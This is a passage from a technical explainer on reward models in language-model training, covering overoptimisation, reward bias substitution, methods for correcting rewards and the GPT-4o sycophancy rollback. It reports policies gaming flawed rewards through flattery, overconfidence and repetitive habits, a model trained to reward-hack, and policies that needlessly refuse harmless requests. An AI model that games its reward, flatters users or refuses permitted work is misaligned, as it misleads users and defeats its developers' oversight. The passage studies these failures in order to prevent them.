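Researchers call this problem *partial identifiability*, and it can persist no matter how much data the developer collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) analysed it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

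An auditor can test whether a reward model favours length itself or the information that longer answers often contain by comparing two answers that differ only in added words that contribute no facts. But the right score may still be unclear. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that features such as length are partly informative. A longer answer can cover more, so a good reward might favour length up to a point, and preference data alone do not show how much of the preference for long answers is justified.

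### Correct order, wrong margins

Accuracy doesn't measure how much higher a reward model scores the better answer, so reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose one reward model scores the better answer 1.0 and the worse one 0.9, while another scores them 1.0 and 0.1. Both have perfect accuracy. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy trained on the first reward model gives the better answer 73.1% of the time, and one trained on the second gives it 99.99% of the time. If the worse answer contains a dangerous mistake, users of the first policy will see it in more than a quarter of replies.

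The developer can partly compensate by lowering $\beta$, since halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every score. But $\beta$ applies to all prompts, so lowering it to widen a margin that is too narrow on medical questions also widens one that is already too wide on questions of taste.

If a reward model ranked all possible answers to every prompt correctly, the optimal policy could not have a lower average true reward than the starting model, because training would multiply the probability of better answers by larger factors. This guarantee no longer holds when the developer adds other signals to the reward. Suppose another signal, after weighting, scores the worse answer 0.2 higher than the better one. With the narrow-margin reward model, the combined reward now favors the worse answer, and the policy gives the better answer only 26.9% of the time. With the wide-margin model,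 the combined reward still favors the better answer, and the policy gives it 99.9% of the time.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers have a practical reason to rely on accuracy. In notes from a 2023 hackathon, published by the open research group EleutherAI, a participant called policy training expensive and fragile and proposed testing reward models directly. The participant assumed that the reward model's quality sets at least a lower bound on the final policy's performance.

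*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. As policies were optimised harder against a small model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. This pattern, known as *overoptimisation*, means that the same reward model can improve a policy or damage it, depending on how far training goes.

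Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a similar set-up to test how well accuracy predicts the outcome. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and optimised policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They also used best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. The starting model generates $n$ answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected.

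They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised on the imperfect reward and $\pi^*$ the one optimised on the true reward. If optimising on the true reward would have raised $J$ from 1 to 3, and optimising on the imperfect one raises it to 2, the result is 0.5.

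The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful for screening out poor reward models, but it was unreliable for choosing the best one, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The most accurate reward model scored 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, on a scale where it would score 1 if it always produced the best policy and 0.5 if it always produced the second best. For mathematics prompts, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome of PPO was only 0.15.

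Changing the test set did little to improve the prediction. Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with answers written by the model they were about to optimise. The model wrote these before optimisation, so they did not include whatever it learned to write during it. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, to 0.64. Collecting more answers per prompt improved the prediction, but only by about 0.05 on Lamparth and colleagues' reading.

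The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because randomly flipped labels make a reward model noisy but don't give it a consistent bias towards flattery or jargon that a policy could exploit everywhere. Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimisation if true rewards and errors both follow normal distributions. If errors vary as much as true rewards, for instance, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and half of any gain in the reward model's score is real, so the policy would keep improving, but more slowly than the score. Their reward models did not follow such a simple rule, and some with similar accuracy led to very different amounts of overoptimisation.

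A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy. The starting model writes the gibberish from the first section once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it at 3.0. If it deserves 0, this mistake adds three millionths of a point to the reward model's average error on the starting model's answers. Yet the optimal policy writes the gibberish 99.9% of the time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low average error does not, in general, guarantee a policy close to the best achievable one, even with a KL penalty.

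Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of answers that the current policy writes, so it learns little when those scores are nearly equal. They showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse in practice than a less accurate one with more widely spread scores. The spread depends on which answers the policy writes, so a reward model that trains one language model well may train another poorly.

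Results with ordinary reward models support the same conclusion, though each is weak evidence on its own. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies on four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average performance, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But Lamparth and colleagues note that the averages differed by only 1.2 points, that each came from a single run, and that the runs did not all use the same KL penalty. Shen and colleagues, who introduced Contrast Instructions, found that extra training on such prompts changed their reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference tests by at most one point, but people found the resulting policy useful more often (57.8% against 50.9%).

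### When removing one bias creates another

The *audit distribution* is the set of prompts and answers used to test a reward. The *policy-induced distribution* is the set that arises after a policy has trained on that reward. The difference matters most when a developer tries to correct a fault.

Suppose an audit shows that a reward model favours long answers. The developer adds a penalty to the score for each extra word and repeats the audit, which shows that the preference for length has gone and accuracy is as good as before. But training still pushes the policy towards high scores, and it may now get them in another undeserved way, such as by sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

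Their analysis starts from a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence and flattery. They fit the reward model's scores $\tilde R$ as closely as possible by a weighted sum of these features on the audit distribution, as in ordinary linear regression. The weight $g_i$ on feature $i$ is the reward's *reliance* on it. The standard correction, or *mitigation*, removes that feature's contribution:

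$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

If the regression gives length a weight of 0.3 points per 100 words, the developer subtracts 0.3 points per 100 words from the reward, which is geometrically a projection. Repeating the regression on the same answers will then give length a weight of exactly zero and leave all the other weights unchanged. The corrected reward will therefore pass this test regardless of how a policy trained on it later behaves.

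Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by comparing two optimal policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward or any other *spurious* feature has changed. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once you know the prompt and the other features.

| Average true reward | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
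|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A contaminated success, in which the correction improves the policy overall but introduces a new bias, is easy to mistake for a full success. The developer may discover the bias only in the next round of complaints. Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help, or because the feature was useful, in which case even a small correction does harm. To find out which, the developer can train policies with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.

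The outcome can also depend on whose judgements the audit uses. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that a principle of preferring neutrality to information predicted 58.0% of human choices in the relevant part of PRISM, but 40.8% in that of the Chatbot Arena data. A developer who estimated a correction from PRISM might subtract a different amount than one who used Chatbot Arena, and so get a different outcome.

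### Why no score on the audit distribution can tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection can produce identical audit results. This holds for any score calculated from the audited answers, including accuracy, win rates and correlations with each feature. It would hold even if the auditor knew the true reward of every audited answer.

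The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Each answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, while the reward model's score is the sum of all three. On the audit distribution the features vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the reward model's reliance on each is 1. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus accuracy.

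The starting policy's features also have mean 0 and variance 1, but they can be correlated. For normal distributions, the formula for the optimal policy gives a simple result. If a reward puts weights $c$ on the features, training moves their averages from 0 to $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations in the starting policy. Removing the weight on length therefore has these effects:

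$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, accuracy}}}{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1 for simplicity, four choices of the correlations produce the four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy (true reward) | Outcome |
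|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third case, the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident and more accurate. The original reward pushed the policy towards long answers, which lowered its confidence and raised its accuracy. The correction removes that push, so confidence rises and accuracy falls. The auditor cannot tell this case from the other three, because the audited answers, their scores before and after the correction, and their true rewards are the same in all four. Average length also falls by the same amount in each, so checking that the trained policy writes shorter answers would not distinguish them either.

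(The published proof gives length and confidence a correlation of +0.5 in the two middle cases, which makes confidence fall. Lamparth and colleagues count any movement as redirection, but a rise fits the idea of substitution better, and the argument works with either sign.)

This proves that misleading audits exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. The normal distributions and additive rewards only simplify the calculation. The essential assumption is that the audited answers don't come from the starting policy, as is usual for a public benchmark. An auditor who has the starting policy's own answers and knows $\beta$ can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to imitate the effect of training, and so estimate how each feature will change. That estimate fails when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy almost never produces, because the sample will contain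 few or none of them.

Even if the starting policy never changes, ranking tests don't measure the spread of the scores, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. A correction usually alters this spread as well as the order. In the constructed cases, subtracting length reduces the standard deviation on the audit distribution from 1.73 to 1.41. A smaller spread has the same effect as a larger $\beta$, so some of the change in the policy may come from weaker training rather than from the removal of a bias.

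### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used 600 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score. At each setting they trained four policies with different random seeds, 12 in all.

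They then tested each policy's knowledge with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires the policy to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
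| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the largest penalty, the policy's stated confidence averaged 84%, but only 41% of its answers were correct. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

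The fall in accuracy is large, although the four runs varied and the 95% confidence interval is 29% to 52%. The evidence that the policy exploited confidence instead of length is less direct. Average confidence rose by only four points, and most of the overconfidence came from the additional wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. They did not test whether this reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policies refused more questions. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

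They also tested for a shift towards sycophancy by asking "are you sure?" after correct answers and counting how often the policy gave way, but found no significant change. A shift was plausible because length and sycophancy are connected in other models. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A penalty on length could therefore favour taking the user's side, but the connection alone doesn't show that it will.

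### Published corrections

The same paper uses five reward models and best-of-n selection to re-examine two published methods for removing length bias. One method fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which seems to remove nearly all of the bias.

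But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction often overshot. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four recent reward models favoured long answers more strongly after the correction. One of them then picked correct solutions 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

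The other method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval, and four of the five then selected better answers. The fifth did worse, winning only 46.2% of comparisons with its original version. Fein, who co-wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

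Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, including the two methods they re-tested, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured the trained or selected answers and reported an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 provided enough evidence to rule out substitution, and none measured how confident the resulting policy was. Many of the corrections may still have worked, but their developers did not collect the evidence to show it.

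### Testing what the trained policy writes

An auditor can distinguish the outcomes by producing the two policies and comparing their answers. If the auditor knows how the average true reward and every other spurious feature changed, the table of outcomes gives the classification. Lamparth and colleagues state this as a second theorem, though it follows almost immediately from their definitions. It also applies to DPO, because the comparison needs only the policies, not a separate reward model.

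The two quantities in the theorem are hard to obtain. The auditor needs a stand-in for the true reward, such as factual accuracy or human judgement. Another language model with the same criteria as the reward model will tend to give high scores to the same mistakes. The auditor also has to list the spurious features in advance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and they acknowledge that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features on the list.

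Tracking more features catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent features at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. Lamparth and colleagues make no adjustment for this, since they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a new bias.

They recommend using at least two starting models from different families and reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction. Comparing the original and corrected rewards on two starting models, with four runs per combination, takes 16 training runs, which a university group that works with small open models can afford. Lamparth and colleagues needed only one rented GPU at a time for their training runs, in which they adjusted a small set of added weights rather than the whole 3-billion-parameter model.

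Best-of-n selection takes less compute because it requires no training, but it can only pick from answers the starting model already writes. With 16 answers per prompt, the page of warnings from the egg example would appear for only about one prompt in 625. A short training run could also miss the page by ending before the policy starts producing it.

For a large commercial model, each training run costs far more, and an outsider can't run the full test without the starting model. An outsider who can obtain the reward model's scores could use them to train an open model instead. But the four cases in the proof differ only in their starting policy, so a correction that works on the open model might still fail on the commercial one. Only the developer can run the test with the starting model, reward mix and $\beta$ that it will use.

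## Revising a reward after training

A developer who finds a fault in a reward has to correct both the reward and any policy already trained on it. Correcting the policy leaves the mistake in the reward, as the first section showed. Correcting the reward does not undo what the policy has already learned, because scores affect a policy only while it trains. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it kept mentioning them.

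The developer can change the reward in four ways: by retraining the reward model on new comparisons, adding a check that withholds reward from answers with a known fault, editing the reward model's internals, or changing the weight of a signal in the reward mix, to zero if necessary.

### Retraining on new comparisons

If a reward model overrates some feature, the developer can add comparisons in which the answer with that feature loses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a reward model for clinical counselling that was trained on about 30,000 comparisons derived from psychologists' annotations. Policies trained on its scores developed patterns such as opening with "Okay" and asking several questions in one reply.

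The researchers went through answers that policies had written during training. They paired high-scoring answers that showed none of the listed habits with answers to the same prompts that showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model, and used it to train a new policy.

The new policy failed in the same way as the old one. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. But the researchers found mostly different habits in the new policy. The new comparisons had apparently corrected some of the reward model's faults, and the policy exploited others. The reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.5% before the repair and 78.6% after it, so it did not reveal the problem.

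This was one experiment on private data. An answer counted as good only if the original reward model scored it in the top quarter, so answers with a fault missing from the list could be labelled good in the new data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that comparisons drawn from a biased policy's own answers can carry its bias into the new reward. Bukharin and colleagues had more success when they alternated between searching for bad answers and retraining, although their policies also deteriorated eventually.

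### Adding a check that withholds reward

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts points for bad habits while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty to a list each time. A smaller language model, the judge, then checks every answer against the list, and the policy trains on

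$$r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so an answer with three listed habits loses 1.5 points. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

Some of these faults are visible only across many answers. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is fine, but without penalties about 60% of replies came to start that way. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot penalise such repetition. The researchers also trained on multi-turn conversations, where the reward model's input includes the policy's earlier replies, but results on MindEval still declined.

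| | Best score without penalties | Late score without penalties | Best score with Dynalize | Late score with Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The MindEval scores should be read with some caution because GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged the benchmark, and three of the five researchers had helped create the benchmark. However, the scores showed the same pattern with a different judge model, Kimi K3.

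Dynalize can respond to a habit only after the policy starts to show it, and its judge has to process every training answer, which adds computation. It also relies on a language model to determine which behaviour is undesirable. Adversarial Reward Auditing withholds reward too, but instead of a written list it uses a classifier that takes the reward model's internal activity as input.

### Editing the reward model's internals

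In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) correct a reward model without retraining it. They remove one direction from the list of numbers the model uses to represent an answer. Lamparth and colleagues included this method when they re-tested published length corrections.

To find the direction for hesitancy, for example, they write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They average the internal lists for the hesitant answers, do the same for the direct ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a *linear probe*, $p$. If $h$ is the list for some new answer, then $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly hesitancy registers in it. The edit subtracts that part:

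$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, this projection leaves nothing along the direction $p$.

The reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum of the list, which makes the edit's effect on the score easy to calculate. If $w$ holds the weights, the edit changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Suppose a hesitant answer has $p \cdot h = 2$ and the reward model penalises the direction, with $w \cdot p = -0.4$. Removing the direction completely ($\alpha = 1$) then raises the answer's score by 0.8.

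#### Biases that shrank

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four recent ones and the older DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they used correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and padded versions averaging 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above a wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. DeBERTa did so more often when it was padded, while several newer models did so less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the familiar bias towards length. The edit narrowed the gap whether a model favoured long or short solutions.

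All five models scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one. When the correct answer was hesitant, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The edit reduced the penalty for hesitancy in every model. After the edit, the models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hesitant answers higher where they did not, which is what a developer would want.

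The reward models also favoured options at particular places in a list, and the edit made three of them more even-handed.

The effect of the edit depends on its strength and on the model. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence on the questions it could answer. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation used to measure this from 0.18 to 0.39 in an 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen. In a Llama model of the same size, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it almost unchanged. The direction apparently carried a bias in the first model and useful information in the second.

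#### Biases that persisted

Sycophancy was hard to edit out of the reward models. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had answered correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. Agreeing with a user is often correct, so the direction that causes the fault also holds useful information.

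The other persistent bias concerns writing style. Scores rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those models. Fein and colleagues think style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

Removing the directions for length, hesitancy and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers describe this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. They also used the edited length scores to pick the best of 64 answers to math problems, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy on an edited reward, so bias substitution remains possible.

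### Changing the weights

If the fault is in how the reward signals are combined, the developer can change only their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on a signal from user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of $w$, the candid answer gets $1.0 + 0.2w$ and the flattering one gets $0.6 + 0.9w$. The totals are equal when $0.4 = 0.7w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.57.

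Which answer scores higher depends only on the ratio of the weights, so reducing the weight on the main signal can have the same effect as increasing the weight on the ratings. The table shows the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.1$, assuming the starting model produces both answers equally often.

| Setting (invented numbers) | Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Lead of the candid answer | Share of candid answers |
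|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 98.2% |
| Ratings added | 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 76.9% |
| Main signal weakened | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 91.7% |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 40.1% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find that most answers were still candid. Together they make flattery the more common answer.

Changing a signal's weight in the reward requires no new labels and no retraining of a reward model, but it affects everything the signal measures. Removing the ratings would end the push towards flattery, but would also discard the information they gave about wrong or useless answers.

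### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them in one model. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

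OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably added to the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The tests before launch were mostly favourable. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could do well on them.

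Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model. It has since called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

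In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised to revise how it collected feedback, weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI mainly promised changes to its launch process. It said that problems with deception, hallucination or personality could now block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

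The rollback and the prompt patch changed which policy users interacted with, but not the reward. Neither statement gives the old or new weights or reports a training run without the thumbs signal. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic of the invented example, but the company called it an early assessment.

### What to do with the trained policy

OpenAI used the two fastest remedies. The others involve more training.

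| Remedy | Speed | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Hours | Very little, though the new instruction may affect other answers | The habit in the policy's weights, which can reappear wherever the prompt is missing or ineffective |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | The update's other improvements | Any faults in the earlier version |
| Further training | A training run and new launch tests | Computing, and possible side effects | Often part of the habit |
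| Full retraining | A longer run from an earlier starting point, and new launch tests | The most computing | Faults in the corrected reward and in any reused data |

A rollback works only if the developer has kept a version from before the fault arose. A rollback would have been less useful for the goblins, because they became more common over several releases. A developer that has published a model's weights can publish better ones but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

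### Does a corrected reward remove an old habit?

Further training is cheaper than starting again, but the policy starts with its old habits. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, which is now the faulty policy. Under the formula for the optimum, the old and new rewards then add up:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_{\text{new}}/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{new}})/\beta}$$

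Suppose the original model wrote a candid and a flattering answer equally often, and the old reward scored the flattering one 0.3 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training raised the share of flattering answers to 95.3%. If the corrected reward scores the two answers equally, further training leaves the share at 95.3%. If it scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, further training lowers the share to 50%, whereas retraining the original model with that same reward would have lowered it to 4.7%.

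The developer can avoid this by measuring the penalty from the original model, which gives further training the same theoretical optimum as full retraining. Training may still not reach that optimum. If the policy flatters 99.9% of the time and the algorithm compares 16 answers per prompt, about 98% of prompts will produce no candid answer to reward.

The experiments suggest that further training weakens a habit without ending it. In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues identified the internal features associated with needless refusals and used their reconstructed reward to continue training a policy that refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Ignoring those features reduced the rate to 10.8%, and penalising them reduced it to 8.2%. The rate of appropriate refusals stayed at about 90% or slightly above. The paper does not report how often the model refused harmless requests before reinforcement learning,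 so it is unclear how much of the acquired habit was left.

They also tried having the faulty policy write several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuning it on the one that scored best under the corrected reward. This reduced needless refusals to 11.5%. They estimate that it gave about 80% of the benefit of the best method with half the computing.

Baldo and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single training run. The "Okay" habit grew as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered the habit. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones became much rarer but lasted until the end of training.

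Removing bad examples from fine-tuning data may do even less. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and as many ordinary examples. On 150 new tasks that it could cheat on, the model scored 63.5 on a hacking scale from 0 to 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations made no difference, but replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points.

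Three quarters of the demonstrations remained in both cases, so deletion's failure is not surprising. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Still, its result matches the formula in one respect, since removing the encouragement for a habit had less effect than training the policy to do something else.

### Models trained with DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so a developer cannot correct the reward first and decide later what to do with the policy. Retraining the reward on new comparisons means retraining the policy. Removing a direction from the model's internals would change both how it writes and what it implicitly rewards.

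With DPO, the developer can still change the preference data. Reducing one dataset's influence on the loss serves a similar purpose to lowering a signal's weight, and removing pairs whose preferred answer has a known fault partly serves as an added check. The developer must then retrain the policy. If training starts from the faulty policy and also uses it as the reference, the new implied reward is added to the old one, as in reinforcement learning.

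Another option is to build a separate reward from the DPO model's behaviour, edit that reward, and continue with reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues compared ways to copy a trained policy and found that DPO copied it slightly better than their reconstructed reward did. Judged against the original's answers, the DPO copy won 49.6% of the time and the copy trained on the reconstructed reward won 48.1%. The advantage of the reconstructed reward was that they could take it apart and correct it, although any error in the reconstruction would enter the correction too.

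### Rewards designed to be revised

Some researchers would treat a reward as provisional from the start. In *inverse reward design*, proposed by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) in *Inverse Reward Design*, a robot takes the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as the definition. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the situations the designer had in mind:

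$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \;\propto\; e^{\,\kappa\, V^*(\tilde r)}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ is a candidate for the true one. $V^*(\tilde r)$ is the average true reward a robot would earn in those situations by following $\tilde r$, and $\kappa$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true rewards from the written one.

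In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in testing, so the written reward's value for lava is not reliable evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose the robot considers three candidate rewards, which value a lava square at −10, 0 and +10, and a shortcut across one such square saves 2 points. In the worst case the shortcut loses 8 points overall, so a cautious robot goes round. In the paper's simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

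Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They hope the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases, so that its uncertainty would prompt a request to revise the reward. Their experiments used small grid worlds and rewards that were weighted sums of features. The calculation requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which would be difficult in complex settings. They also assume that designers make independent errors, but a labeller who likes flattery makes the same error every time.

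*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) keeps a faulty handwritten reward and uses human preferences to learn a correction to add to it. A few corrections may be enough if the reward is wrong in only a few situations, and the original remains available for comparison. The supporting proof covers problems with a limited number of states and a true reward that depends linearly on known features, conditions far from those of open-ended text.

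#### Ensembles

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways to combine the scores: use the lowest, or subtract a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement.

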